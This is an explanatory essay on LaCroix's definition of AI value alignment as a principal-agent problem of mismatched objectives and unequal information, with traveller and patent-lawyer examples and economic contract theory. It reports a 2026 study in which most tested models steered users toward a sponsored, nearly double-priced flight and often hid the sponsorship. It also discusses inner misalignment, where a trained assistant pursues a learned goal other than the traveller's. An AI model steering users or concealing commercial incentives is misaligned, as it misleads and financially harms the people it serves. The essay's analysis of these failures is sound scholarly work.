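# The Value Alignment Problem as a Problem of Delegation: Mismatched Objectives and Unequal Information

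## Delegating a task, and two ways it can go wrong

The value alignment problem is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. A similar problem arises when people delegate work to one another, as shareholders do to a manager and voters do to a representative. The person doing the work may do something that the others would not have chosen. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf someone does a task, and the *agent* is whoever carries it out. AI researchers have borrowed both terms, usually with a human as the principal and an AI system as the agent.

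### A traveller and an assistant

Suppose a traveller tells an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight from New York to Lisbon. The cheaper of the two available flights costs 420 dollars and includes a nine-hour wait between planes. The other is direct and costs 460 dollars. The traveller would pay 150 dollars to avoid the wait, but she did not think to say so. The assistant follows her instruction and books the cheaper flight.

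The *true objective* is what the principal wants from the task, which here is a low fare, with a penalty of 150 dollars for a long wait. The assistant instead pursues an *objective function*, the mathematical quantity that people train or tell an AI system to maximise or minimise, which in this case is the fare alone. The fare is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and a decent one as long as cheap flights are also bearable. The first flight is 40 dollars cheaper, but its long wait makes it 110 dollars worse by the true objective. Those 110 dollars are the *agency loss*, the gap between the result the principal wanted and the result delegation produced.

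Machine learning has the same structure. The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, uses the example of image recognition. The designers want a system that labels new pictures correctly. Training cannot optimise that directly, so it optimises a number computed from pictures that already have labels, such as *p*(*ŷ* = *y* | *x*, *θ*), the probability that the predicted label *ŷ* matches the true label *y*, given the image *x* and the model *θ*. Raising this number also improves the labelling of new pictures if it is a good proxy, but with a poor proxy the system can score well and still mislabel them.

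Travellers often leave preferences out of their instructions, and some recent tests of AI agents simulate this. In the travel tasks of *UserBench* (2025), a simulated traveller who wants a direct flight says only that she keeps a packed schedule and likes to minimise transit time. *AcCoRD* (2026) also includes preferences that form only after the agent mentions a relevant fact, so no first instruction could have contained them. In *Trip+* (2026), plans that met a traveller's explicit constraints still fitted her unstated preferences badly. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of any model with a simulated user, 0.5184, which the paper counts as weak.

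Such tests also rely on proxies for scoring. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) describes a run of a UserBench task in which the model GPT-6 Luna helped a traveller with a business trip to Florence. It named the cheapest matching hotel and the cheapest flight with a moderate connection, and left the decision to the traveller. It earned no reward, because only options that the assistant itself records as chosen count towards the reward. A system trained on that reward would presumably learn to choose before the traveller had decided.

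In a second case, the assistant has the right objective, including the penalty for waiting, but it has access to hundreds of fares while the traveller learns only of the one it books. This is an *informational asymmetry*, meaning that one party knows something relevant to the task that the other does not. The traveller can no longer tell whether she got a good flight. She did get one, though, so this asymmetry alone has harmed only her peace of mind.

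Even when both parties want the same thing, delegation can fail if the one who acts lacks the relevant knowledge. Suppose Lisbon had two airports and the traveller's meeting was next to the smaller one. An assistant that didn't know this could send her to the wrong side of the city, even if it was as intent on minimising her trouble as she was. LaCroix reduces the problem to a game in which the principal picks a number, the agent guesses it, and both receive a payoff only if the guess is right. With ten numbers to choose from, a blind guess fails nine times in ten, although the two players want exactly the same thing.

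The traveller's ignorance can also harm her by leading her to give bad instructions. If she asks for a Tuesday flight because she believes Tuesdays are cheap, and the assistant has a Wednesday fare at half the price, an assistant that simply obeys will waste her money. This failure can accurately be described either as her lack of information or as the assistant pursuing her words instead of her aim, and much of the later disagreement starts from cases like this.

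In the third version both things go wrong at once, and there is experimental evidence of this. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 large language models recommend flights for a booking company that earns a commission from certain airlines. The company's standing instructions suggested but did not require that the models favour those airlines. The user did not know all the flights on offer, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In a second experiment, the user asked for a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and many did not disclose the sponsorship. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in this test, so the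 rates describe early 2026 and are not a guide to current products.

The company put its commission in the objective on purpose, so nobody wrote the objective down wrongly in this case. *Objective mismatch* means any difference between what the agent pursues and the principal's true objective, whatever the reason. *Objective misspecification* is the narrower case in which someone wrote down or measured the objective wrongly. The traveller with the nine-hour wait suffered from misspecification, while the one with the sponsored ticket suffered from another kind of mismatch and also didn't know the alternatives.

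A replication seems at first to show which of the two caused the harm. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reran the test on ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and two older OpenAI models. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The researchers then added a short request from the user for a neutral comparison table first, without changing the company's instruction. The rate fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models.

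The request for neutrality worked as a second instruction and probably changed the model's objective. The researchers counted what the model recommended, not what the traveller bought, so a better-informed traveller cannot explain the change in the recommendation. Although a table of fares is information, the result therefore doesn't show that unequal information was the whole problem.

### Three kinds of unequal information

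Economists distinguish several ways in which information can be unequal, and LaCroix takes over three of them.

An agent has *hidden knowledge* when, before delegation, it knows something about itself or the task that the principal does not. For example, a job applicant knows how skilled she is, but the hiring committee has to guess. The resulting problem is called *adverse selection*.

With *hidden action*, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. For example, a customer who orders groceries online wants fresh ones, but the grocer wants to get rid of whatever is about to expire, and the customer doesn't see him fill the bag. Economists call the resulting problem *moral hazard*.

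Unlike hidden knowledge and hidden action, *non-verifiability* can arise even when the principal and the agent know exactly the same facts, because no third party can confirm them. If the traveller said aloud that she would not accept a long wait, and no recording exists, a card company handling her refund claim cannot establish what she asked for. This matters because the usual economic remedies for the other two problems assume that someone, such as a court, can check the facts afterwards.

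None of these covers the traveller with the meeting near the smaller airport. In that case, the agent acts without knowing something the principal knows. For AI, this case is at least as important as the others, because much of what people want from a task is known only to them.

### The standard definition and its gaps

Discussions of the alignment problem usually start with a warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener (1960) wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it is running, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This warning is about objectives, but it follows a sentence about information, which says we must expect unsatisfactory results when two parties foreign to each other pursue a common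 purpose and communicate incompletely about it. In his account, people's inability to interfere is also partly a lack of information, because the machine acts before they have the data they would need to stop it.

Wiener did not separate these two problems, and one of his examples involves both. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. It fills his warehouse with bottles he cannot sell, and he goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He might have kept his factory if he had given it a better objective than maximum output, or if he had learned of the problem sooner.

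The modern wording comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* treats the problem as a flaw in how his field defines success. The field counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives. But a machine has no objectives of its own, so people must supply them, and they may supply the wrong ones, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), cites Russell for what has become the standard definition of the goal, "to ensure that powerful AI is properly aligned with human values".

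Gabriel divides this task into two questions. The technical question is how to encode values in an artificial agent so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative question is which values, if any, people ought to encode. For the flight to Lisbon, the technical question is how to get the 150-dollar penalty into the objective function, and the normative one is whether it belongs there. The second is harder than it looks. Gabriel lists six things with which an AI system might align, and they could lead to quite different tickets:

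- The traveller's *instructions* favour the 420-dollar flight.
- Her *intentions* favour the direct one.
- Her *revealed preferences*, read off from past bookings, might favour an airline she uses out of habit.
- Her *informed preferences* might rule that airline out, if she knew how often it cancels.
- Her *interests* might favour a later departure and a night's sleep.
- Her *values*, or her society's, might count against the flight altogether.

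Gabriel also doubts that engineers can settle the technical question first and add whatever values they like afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which fits moral theories based on maximising some good more easily than it fits theories of rights. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, finds that the division between technical and value questions is still common. It argues that the division is convenient for narrowing a research paper but obscures how the two sides interact.

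The standard definition leaves two questions open. The first is whose values count. In the sponsored-flight test, an assistant that sells the expensive ticket serves the company well and the traveller badly, and the term "human values" does not specify which of them is the principal. Gabriel raises this question himself. Much technical work does not address it because most technical discussion assumes one person and one agent, as Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*.

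Saying that a system should match human values describes success but doesn't explain what causes failure. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, therefore asks when misalignment tends to arise and proposes a definition based on two conditions: a misaligned objective function and an informational asymmetry.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

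The dispute over these two conditions depends on the difference between *necessary* and *sufficient*. A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always follows from it. A ticket is necessary for boarding an international flight but not sufficient, because the airline also requires a passport.

The number-guessing game is a counterexample to the claim that objective mismatch is necessary for failure, because the players share one objective and usually lose. A counterexample to the claim that mismatch is sufficient would be a case with a mismatch and no failure. Luck easily produces such cases. For example, an assistant that looks only at fares books the right flight on a day when the cheapest one also happens to be direct. Nobody in the debate relies much on lucky cases, however. People usually mean that a condition *can* produce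 failure by itself, without the other condition.

A more serious counterexample is a traveller who can see every fare, watches the assistant, and cancels the bad booking before she pays. The assistant's objective is still wrong, but it does her no harm. Economists have a general version of this argument, in which a fully informed principal controls the agent through a contract. But the traveller needed the power to cancel in time as well as information, and Wiener worried about machines that act too fast for people to intervene.

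The question is whether delegating to an AI system fails because of the wrong objective, because of unequal information, or only when both occur together.

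## The structural definition and its two conditions

LaCroix's answer is that either condition can be enough. He defines the value alignment problem as one that "arises from the dynamics of multi-agent interactions involving the delegation of tasks", where a human principal delegates and an AI system is the agent. In LaCroix's 2026 wording, the problem can arise whenever at least one of two conditions holds:

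- (a) "The agent's objective function is misaligned with the true objective of the principal(s)".
- (b) "There are informational asymmetries between the principal and the agent".

He calls this the *structural definition*. It describes only the kind of situation in which delegating to an AI system can go wrong, and leaves open which values are right and how engineers should encode them.

An inclusive "or" joins the two conditions, so the problem can arise from mismatched objectives, unequal information, or both. Strictly, "whenever" does not mean "only when", so the wording doesn't exclude failures that meet neither condition. For example, an assistant with the right objective and all the traveller's information might still add two fares wrongly. LaCroix presumably means the conditions to be exhaustive, since otherwise the definition would leave such cases undecided. The arithmetic error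 would then be a different kind of malfunction.

Because the definition says "can arise", the lucky booking, in which the cheapest flight happened to be direct, meets condition (a) without counting as a failure. In the introduction to the same paper, though, LaCroix writes that misalignment "emerges" whenever the objectives are "mis-specified" or an asymmetry exists, which would make the lucky booking a case of misalignment. The word "mis-specified" is also too narrow. Nobody misspecified anything when the booking company told its assistant to favour the airlines that pay commission, yet the formal definition covers that case.

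The definition picks out a class of problems by the conditions that give rise to them. As the philosopher of science Rune Nyrup (2026) observes in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a review of LaCroix's book, it does not directly define alignment or misalignment. Someone could similarly define a fire hazard as any place with fuel and something to light it, without explaining what a fire is. To decide whether a particular booking went wrong, one still needs an account of what the traveller wanted. LaCroix seems content with this. In his view, alignment is always relative to some principal and a matter of degree, and people who talk of solving the alignment problem mistake a class of problems for a single one.

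### From an argument about language to three axes

The definition began as a step in an argument about language. In his 2022 draft, LaCroix argued that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. He used the principal-agent problem to support a premise of that argument, that alignment depends on passing information between people and machines.

*The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024), the published successor to the draft, treats the alignment problem as a type of principal-agent problem but contradicts its own definition. It states the definition with an "or" between the two conditions, then concludes that informational asymmetries are "necessary and sufficient" for such problems, while misaligned values are neither. If an asymmetry is necessary, a mismatch can never produce the problem by itself, and condition (a) is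 redundant. If an asymmetry is strictly sufficient, "can arise" is too weak. LaCroix's wider argument that information is the real cause may have merit, but it does not fit this definition.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2025) is a textbook organised around the definition, with one chapter each on objectives, information and principals. Bias and fairness come under objectives, transparency under information, and the human costs of AI under principals. In an interview for Durham University's *New book delves into the ethical dilemmas of using AI* (2025), LaCroix said he had been teaching a course on computing and society and could not find a suitable textbook. He also said the book deals with systems already in use, unlike academic discussions of hypothetical machines with general intelligence. These aims help to explain why the definition is so broad,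 since it has to connect most of the topics in a course on AI ethics.

The 2026 paper keeps the definition almost word for word and adds a reason for the "or". A human agent already has her own values, whereas an artificial agent has only the objectives people program into it. Those objectives are flawed because nobody can specify an objective function completely and correctly. LaCroix concludes that mismatch can generate the problem in AI, even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient in economics.

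This argument skips a step. Machines get their objectives from their makers, which explains where a mismatch comes from but not why a fully informed principal couldn't correct it, as she can in the economic model. The missing step may be that the economist's remedy is a contract, and an AI system's objective function plays much the same role. If nobody can write that function completely, even a principal who knows everything about the agent can't correct the mismatch this way. LaCroix does not spell this out, but without something like it condition (a) has little support of its own.

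The paper also describes three *axes* along which a system can be more or less misaligned. The objectives axis concerns how accurately the system's formal objectives capture the principal's goals. The information axis concerns how well people can observe, understand and verify what the system does. The principals axis concerns whose goals count. LaCroix places both "shareholders", meaning anyone who builds, deploys, regulates or uses a system, and "stakeholders", the people it affects, on this axis.

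So the definition has two conditions, while the framework has three axes. The extra axis, principals, appears in the definition only as the "(s)" in "principal(s)". That may be the right place for it, since LaCroix says that every instance of misalignment belongs to a particular principal or set of principals. As in the sponsored flights example, one has to name the principal before asking whether condition (a) holds. The principals axis therefore looks less like another cause of failure than something to specify before looking for causes.

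### Predictive policing

LaCroix calls the axes "orthogonal but interacting". He uses "orthogonal" to mean that an improvement along one axis doesn't guarantee an improvement along another, and that misalignment can arise along any one of them independently. He describes this as "analytical separability, not empirical independence", meaning that the axes are conceptually distinct but each affects the others in a working system.

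His main example is predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. The declared aim is to reduce crime, but the software cannot optimise that directly, so it predicts where crime is likely. Because it cannot observe future crime either, developers train it on records of past arrests. Arrests depend on where the police already are, so they measure police activity better than they measure crime.

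This can reinforce itself. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and a police department sends 60 patrols to North and 40 to South. If each patrol makes one arrest, there will be 60 recorded arrests in North and 40 in South. A model that divides next year's patrols in proportion to arrests will recommend 60 and 40 again, and the next year's records will seem to confirm that split. If the department instead moves ten patrols each year to the district with more arrests, North will have 70 patrols after one year and all 100 after four, even though the two districts still have the same amount of crime. LaCroix cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who calls predictive policing a "crime production algorithm".

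So far, the problem is on the objectives axis, because the proxy has diverged from the goal. Information also matters, because the residents of North know how often officers stop them and the department knows where it sent its cars, while the developers may have only the arrest data. The principals axis is relevant because the residents bear most of the consequences and have the least power to correct the model.

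LaCroix is not consistent about where the biased arrest data belong. In one passage, he treats them as a proxy problem on the objectives axis. In another, he places the bias in data collection on the information axis and says that it then distorts the objective function. If the axes are conceptually separable, he should assign the same fault to the same axis in both passages.

The phrase "biased data" probably covers two facts here: the model's target is arrests when the goal is less crime, and the developers do not know how far the arrests reflect the patrols. Either can change while the other stays the same. If the developers get the patrol records, they can divide arrests by patrols and find the same rate in both districts, one arrest per patrol. If the department kept using the old model anyway, the mismatch would remain even though everyone knew about it. Conversely, developers who had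 set out to predict crime itself, but had only arrest data, would still not know how far the arrests reflected the patrols. The two conditions are therefore separate, though LaCroix's own use of the example blurs the distinction.

The example also stretches condition (b), which concerns asymmetries between the principal and the *agent*. The agent here is the software, but the example describes unequal knowledge among developers, police and residents. LaCroix may well be right about these inequalities, which he goes on to treat as a form of power, but they fall on the information axis only if that axis covers more than condition (b) does.

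Improving alignment on one axis can also worsen it on another. A more faithful objective may require more data and more complex training, which makes the system harder to understand. Consulting more of the people affected may make the objective harder to write down, because they want different things. LaCroix concludes that institutions such as auditors and regulators have to keep managing alignment, and that developers cannot settle it permanently when they design a system.

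### Whether every delegation counts

If any asymmetry satisfies condition (b), the definition excludes almost nothing. Nearly every delegation worth making would satisfy (b), because people often delegate to an agent that knows more than they do. The traveller, for example, uses an assistant because it can search hundreds of fares and she can't. Condition (a) is hardly stricter. LaCroix holds that objective functions are always proxies and that nobody can specify one completely, so some mismatch exists for all but the simplest tasks.

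The wording "can arise" partly avoids this difficulty. The definition then claims only that the problem is possible in every delegation, which is believable, and not that it has occurred. But a definition that covers all delegations equally does not help distinguish the good ones from the bad, so LaCroix has to rely on differences of degree. His *scaling hypothesis for value-aligned AI* holds that alignment gets harder as models become more general, as people use them in more settings, and as the people affected become more diverse. He presents it as a claim about how the axes interact, not as a theorem.

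LaCroix's contrasting case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He attributes part of its success to its narrow, easily formalised target and the small number of people with a direct stake in it. But AlphaFold is a deep neural network, and LaCroix says people cannot trace how such networks reach their outputs. Condition (b) therefore holds even though AlphaFold is one of his best examples of alignment.

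AlphaFold is weak evidence for the scaling hypothesis because it differs from a chatbot in more than breadth. Biologists can determine a protein's shape by experiment and compare it with the prediction, but no such check exists for much of what people ask of a chatbot.

That difference suggests a repair to condition (b): count an asymmetry only if sharing the missing information would have changed the result. A traveller whose assistant booked the best fare would have gained nothing from seeing the others. But if the assistant didn't know about her meeting near the smaller airport, telling it would have got her a different ticket. How AlphaFold works does not matter to a biologist whose experiment has already confirmed the shape it predicted. However, people can often apply this test only after the event, which is a problem because LaCroix wants his axes to help diagnose systems that are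 still in use or not yet released.

LaCroix relies on degrees of misalignment, but he also raises a problem with measuring them. He argues that one must formalise the true objective before measuring how far a system falls short of it. Anyone who could do that could use the result to build a better proxy, so the measurement is possible only where there is little need for it. He concludes that for sufficiently complex objectives, measuring degrees of misalignment is impossible in principle.

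This seems too strong. The traveller can tell that one itinerary is worse than another without writing down the function behind her judgement, and a few hundred such judgements would be enough to rank two assistants. Her judgements are also a proxy, since she may be tired or badly informed when she makes them, so the measurement would be imprecise but still possible. LaCroix is more convincing when he says that someone must decide how much error is acceptable, and for whom.

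### Where inner alignment belongs

LaCroix also relates his axes to a distinction common in AI safety, which he takes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. *Outer alignment* means that the training objective captures what people want, and *inner alignment* means that the trained system pursues that objective. In the 2026 paper, the objectives axis corresponds roughly to outer alignment and the information axis to inner alignment.

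The first pairing is easy to accept, because a fare that leaves out waiting time is both a bad training objective and a clear case of condition (a). The pairing of inner alignment with information is harder to defend. Suppose developers train a travel assistant on exactly the right objective, which accounts for long waits, but one airline operates every direct flight in the training data. The assistant learns to favour that airline and gets a perfect training score. A year later the airline begins to sell connections with nine-hour waits, and the assistant books them. The assistant is now pursuing something other than what the traveller wants, which is an objective mismatch even though the developers specified the objective correctly.

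LaCroix would trace such a failure to the principal's inability to observe or interpret the system's internal state. But even if the traveller could read that state perfectly, the assistant would still prefer the airline. She could then refuse the ticket, which is a real benefit, but the system would be no better aligned than before. The fault lies in what the assistant learned to pursue, and the traveller's ignorance explains only why nobody caught it.

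The wording of condition (a) probably encourages the confusion. "The agent's objective function" could mean the function that developers used in training, which would put the airline case under (b), or whatever the trained system actually pursues, which would put it under (a).

LaCroix's remarks on proxies support the wider meaning. He counts training data as a proxy for the conditions a system will meet in use, and he discusses proxies under the objectives axis. That proxy fails in the airline case, yet he lists robustness to changed conditions under information. Nyrup notices a related gap in the official definition, which mentions only the objective function although the book discusses many other kinds of proxy.

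The mapping has some merit. Much of the work on inner failures consists of gathering information. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to find out what a network is computing. Before release, nobody can be sure which objective a system has learned, just as a hiring committee can't be sure about an unknown applicant.

An inner failure also need not involve a rival objective. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone*, LaCroix describes the inner problem as a mismatch between a well-specified objective function and the system's behaviour. One source of this mismatch is *local optima*, which are solutions better than all similar ones. Training can stop at one even when a much better solution exists further away. The resulting system may perform its task badly without pursuing a different objective. Neither "objective mismatch" nor "informational asymmetry" describes that failure well.

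### Nyrup's objections

Nyrup accepts the objectives axis without reservation. Talk of delegated tasks and poor proxies, he thinks, captures what is appealing in the standard definitions and replaces loose language about values with something concrete. He also values the general idea that many issues in AI ethics arise from the same conditions of delegation. His doubts concern the other two axes and the name. (The *Journal of Applied Philosophy* has also reviewed the book, in Humphreys's *Book Review* (2026).)

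Nyrup grants that principals often lack relevant facts about AI systems, but he doubts that the analogy with economics goes much deeper. In the economic cases, the agent usually knows more about its own behaviour and abilities than the principal does. An AI system may not have access to such information, or be able to use it as a person would. If neither side knows how the system will behave, calling this an information asymmetry assumes self-knowledge that the system may not have.

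When an agent knows something that its principal does not, the principal can try to get the agent to reveal it. An employer, for instance, can offer job applicants a choice of terms, including some that only skilled applicants would find attractive. But an assistant that has no information about how well it handles unusual routes cannot reveal this under any terms, so someone has to test it to find out.

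The best reply on LaCroix's behalf is that much of the relevant information isn't about the system itself. The assistant's input includes hundreds of fares that the traveller doesn't have, and they affect which flight it books. This asymmetry exists whether or not we say the assistant "knows" the fares, and it requires no self-knowledge.

The reply doesn't justify everything LaCroix says about information. His AI version of adverse selection is the opacity of deep neural networks, which their developers cannot decipher, but he doesn't show that the networks are better informed than the developers. He also changes the meaning of non-verifiability by applying it to a different, though serious, problem, in which the principal herself, and not only a third party, cannot tell whether an output meets her objective. This can happen when a system's work becomes too complex for people to check.

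In the 2026 paper LaCroix explains informational asymmetries as cases in which the principal lacks enough knowledge to assess, verify or predict what the agent does. Because this explanation mentions only the principal's knowledge, it has room for shared ignorance. It also excludes his own number-guessing game, where the principal knows the number and the agent doesn't. A wording that covered every case would have to say that at least one party lacks information relevant to the task, or cannot prove it to others. The cases then call for different remedies:

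| Who knows the relevant fact | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Only the principal | The traveller's meeting is near the smaller airport | The assistant asks where she is going |
| Only the agent | The assistant has seen hundreds of fares | The traveller asks for a list |
| Neither | How the assistant will handle an unusual route | Someone tests it |
| Both, but they cannot prove it | The traveller said aloud that she would not accept a long wait | Someone keeps a recording |

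Nyrup's objection to the principals axis concerns people who never took part in the delegation. He imagines a child who dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, and who never used the technology made from them. Her death is a grave injustice. Nyrup doubts that treating it as a problem of task delegation helps anyone understand it better, since part of the injustice is that she had no place in the delegation.

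LaCroix could answer that the principals axis covers exclusion. He counts affected people among the principals, and he wants anyone assessing a system to ask who had no say in it and whether it should exist. But this changes the meaning of "principal" from the person on whose behalf someone does a task to anyone whose interests ought to count. It also means that delegation plays no part in explaining the child's death, since the child would have died even if the chips had gone into washing machines.

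A narrower version of the axis, which included people outside the delegation only when the result of the delegated task harms them, would survive the objection. The residents of the over-policed district would still count, because the software's forecasts send patrols to their streets. The child in the mine would not, and the wrong done to her would need another description, such as a violation of labour rights. LaCroix's definition would lose some of the breadth that a textbook needs, but it would be about delegation throughout.

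Nyrup's last suggestion is to keep the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis and treat it as one part of a larger class of delegation problems. He admits this may be a quibble about terminology, but he thinks it matters for an author who dislikes imprecise language. LaCroix can reply that informational failures belong under the name because they also produce results that people did not want. For example, an assistant that sends the traveller to the wrong airport has not done what she intended, even if its objective matches hers.

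Nyrup and LaCroix start from different versions of the standard definition of the value alignment problem. Nyrup defines it as the challenge of ensuring that AI systems pursue goals or encode values that match human ones, so an assistant that merely lacks an address still counts as aligned. LaCroix, in 2026, defines it as the challenge of ensuring that systems *act* in accordance with human intentions or values, which the same assistant fails to do. The claim that unequal information can cause misalignment even when objectives match is therefore a substantive claim about behaviour under LaCroix's definition, but false by definition under Nyrup's.

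## What the economics of delegation says about each condition

LaCroix took his two conditions from economics, where researchers have studied them both separately and together. The two parties can have the same or different objectives, and the same or different information, which gives four cases.

An inventor hires a lawyer to apply for a patent. The patent is worth 100 to her, and a failed application is worth nothing (all sums are in thousands of dollars). The application succeeds with probability 0.8 if the lawyer works hard and 0.4 if he takes it easy. He would work hard for a payment of 10, but not for less.

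Hard work costs 10 and raises the expected value of the application from 40 to 80. If the inventor could do the work herself at the same cost, she would work hard and expect to gain 80 − 10 = 70. Her agency loss is the amount by which her expected gain falls short of 70 when the lawyer does the work.

| | Both have the same information | One knows something the other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Same objective | The lawyer also wants the value of the patent less the cost of the work. He works hard unprompted, and the gain is 70 | In LaCroix's number-guessing game, the agent guesses blindly and wins one time in ten |
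| Different objectives | The lawyer cares only about his pay and his effort, but the inventor can see how hard he works. She pays him 10 and keeps 70 | The inventor cannot see how hard he works. She promises him 25 if he gets the patent, and keeps 60 |

The two cases in the bottom row are versions of a model that Laffont and Martimort (2001) use in *The Theory of Incentives I* to explain how contracts affect behaviour. The agent in their model is a person who responds to pay, so the results may not carry over to AI systems.

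### Different objectives, same information

Suppose the lawyer wants money, dislikes work and has no interest in the patent. For a flat fee, he would not work hard. But the inventor can see how hard he works, so she offers him 10 for hard work and nothing otherwise. He accepts (an extra dollar would persuade him if he hesitated). She expects 80 − 10 = 70, as much as if she had done the work herself, even though their objectives still differ as much as before.

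Laffont and Martimort state the general result that if the agent has a different objective but no private information, the principal can offer "a contract which perfectly controls the agent", and the agent will do what the principal would have done herself. LaCroix relies on this passage to argue that misaligned values alone cannot produce a principal-agent problem in economics. He adds that the claim can be proved in the model, though one might still doubt that it holds in the real world.

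That doubt is reasonable, because the result depends on more than information. The model includes a court that can also observe the lawyer's effort and punishes anyone who breaks the contract. Laffont and Martimort point out that this assumption is easy to overlook, because everyone in the model keeps to the contract and so the court never has to punish anybody. If the inventor could see how hard the lawyer worked but could not prove it in court, the lawyer might slack off and still demand his 10, or she might refuse to pay him for hard work he had done.

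When Laffont and Martimort consider non-verifiability on its own, they find that it generally does not distort the outcome. Since both parties know the truth, a contract can require each to report it and set the payments so that neither gains by lying. Non-verifiability is therefore, in theory, the least damaging of the three kinds of unequal information that LaCroix borrows, as long as a court can enforce the payments.

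LaCroix also explains the result by saying that complete information gives the principal complete bargaining power. In the model, complete information lets her control what the agent does, but her bargaining power comes from a separate assumption, that she makes one offer and he can only accept or refuse it. If the lawyer could bargain, he would probably get some of the 70 for himself, and he would still work hard because that leaves more to divide.

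Delegation with fully shared information is also rare. Laffont and Martimort quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that a principal chooses an agent for his specialised knowledge and can never hope to check the agent's performance completely.

### Hidden effort

Now suppose the inventor cannot see how hard the lawyer works. She can base his pay only on the result, which she and the court can both observe. She promises him a bonus if he gets the patent, but she cannot fine him if he fails, because he has no savings.

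If the bonus is *B*, hard work gives him 0.8*B* − 10 on average and taking it easy gives him 0.4*B*. He works hard only if 0.8*B* − 10 is at least 0.4*B*, so *B* must be at least 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25. In general, the bonus has to equal the cost of the effort divided by how much the effort raises the chance of success. The inventor pays 25 in eight cases out of ten, or 20 on average, and keeps 60.

The lawyer now receives 20 for work that costs him 10. Economists call the extra 10 a *rent*. It moves from the inventor to the lawyer, and nothing is wasted, since the application is as likely to succeed as before.

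With a less valuable patent, hidden effort does cause waste. Suppose the patent is worth only 40. Hard work is still worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 16 to 32 at a cost of 10, and an inventor who could see the lawyer's effort would keep 22. If she cannot see it, she must pay 20 on average to get hard work, which leaves her with 12. She does better to pay nothing, accept less effort and keep 16. The inventor and lawyer are then 6 worse off in total than if she could see his effort. The same happens for any patent worth between 25 and 50.

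These losses depend on the lawyer's lack of savings. If he could afford to lose money, the inventor could pay him 15 for a success and fine him 10 for a failure. If he worked hard, he would receive 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = 10 on average, which equals the cost of his work. If he took it easy, he would receive nothing on average. The inventor would keep 70 again. If he could afford a fine of only 4, she would have to pay him 21 for a success and would keep 64.

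Another solution is to sell him the invention for 70. If he works hard, he expects 80 − 10 − 70 = 0, and if he takes it easy, he expects to lose 30. He therefore works hard, and the inventor gets 70 whatever happens. She still cannot see what he does, so hidden action alone does not guarantee a loss, even when the agent would rather not make the effort.

The sale and the contract with the fine have the same effect on the lawyer's behaviour because both make him bear the full consequences of his effort. The sale arguably ends the delegation, since the lawyer now works for himself, but under the contract he is still her agent. The problem can therefore be solved without ending the delegation.

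They also expose him to risk. One time in five, a lawyer who buys the invention and works hard loses his 70 and has worked for nothing. If he is *risk-neutral*, meaning that he cares only about averages, he accepts this. A more cautious lawyer might pay only 60, leaving the inventor with the same amount as under the bonus. The inventor's loss also depends on there being some luck in the result. If hard work always succeeded and taking it easy always failed, she could tell from the result whether the lawyer had worked hard, and could simply pay him 10 for doing so.

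Adam Smith described a real case of hidden action, which Laffont and Martimort retell. Some French landlords supplied their tenants with cattle and took half the harvest, but the tenants kept everything they earned by using the cattle to carry goods. The landlords complained that the tenants used the cattle this way at every opportunity.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), a paper on AI, uses a similar example. A miner's hard work raises the chance of a large gold find, worth 2,000 dollars instead of 500, from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage he doesn't work hard. A bonus of 100 dollars for a large find makes him do so, and the owner's expected profit rises from 1,000 to about 1,433 dollars. The bonus seems larger than it needs to be. If hard work costs the miner 10 dollars, as the paper's figures appear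 to imply, a bonus of 30 dollars would be enough, and the owner's expected profit would be 1,480 dollars.

### Hidden knowledge

The lawyer may also know something the inventor doesn't before he takes the job. Suppose his success is now certain, but the work will cost him either 10 or 50, depending on how familiar he is with this kind of invention. The inventor knows only that the two costs are equally likely. If she knew his cost, she would pay him exactly that and keep either 90 or 50, an average of 70.

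Without that knowledge she can offer 50, which he always accepts, and keep 50. Or she can offer 10, which he accepts only when the work is easy for him, and keep 90 half the time, or 45 on average. So she offers 50 and is, on average, 20 worse off than if she had known. She can't solve this by asking him, since a lawyer with easy work would gain 40 by claiming that it was hard.

If she sells him the invention for 70 before he finds out how hard the work will be, she loses nothing. The average cost of the work is 30, so he expects to gain 100 − 30 − 70 = 0, and he buys it. As with hidden effort, this works only if he is risk-neutral and can afford the price. If he already knows that the work will cost him 50, he will refuse.

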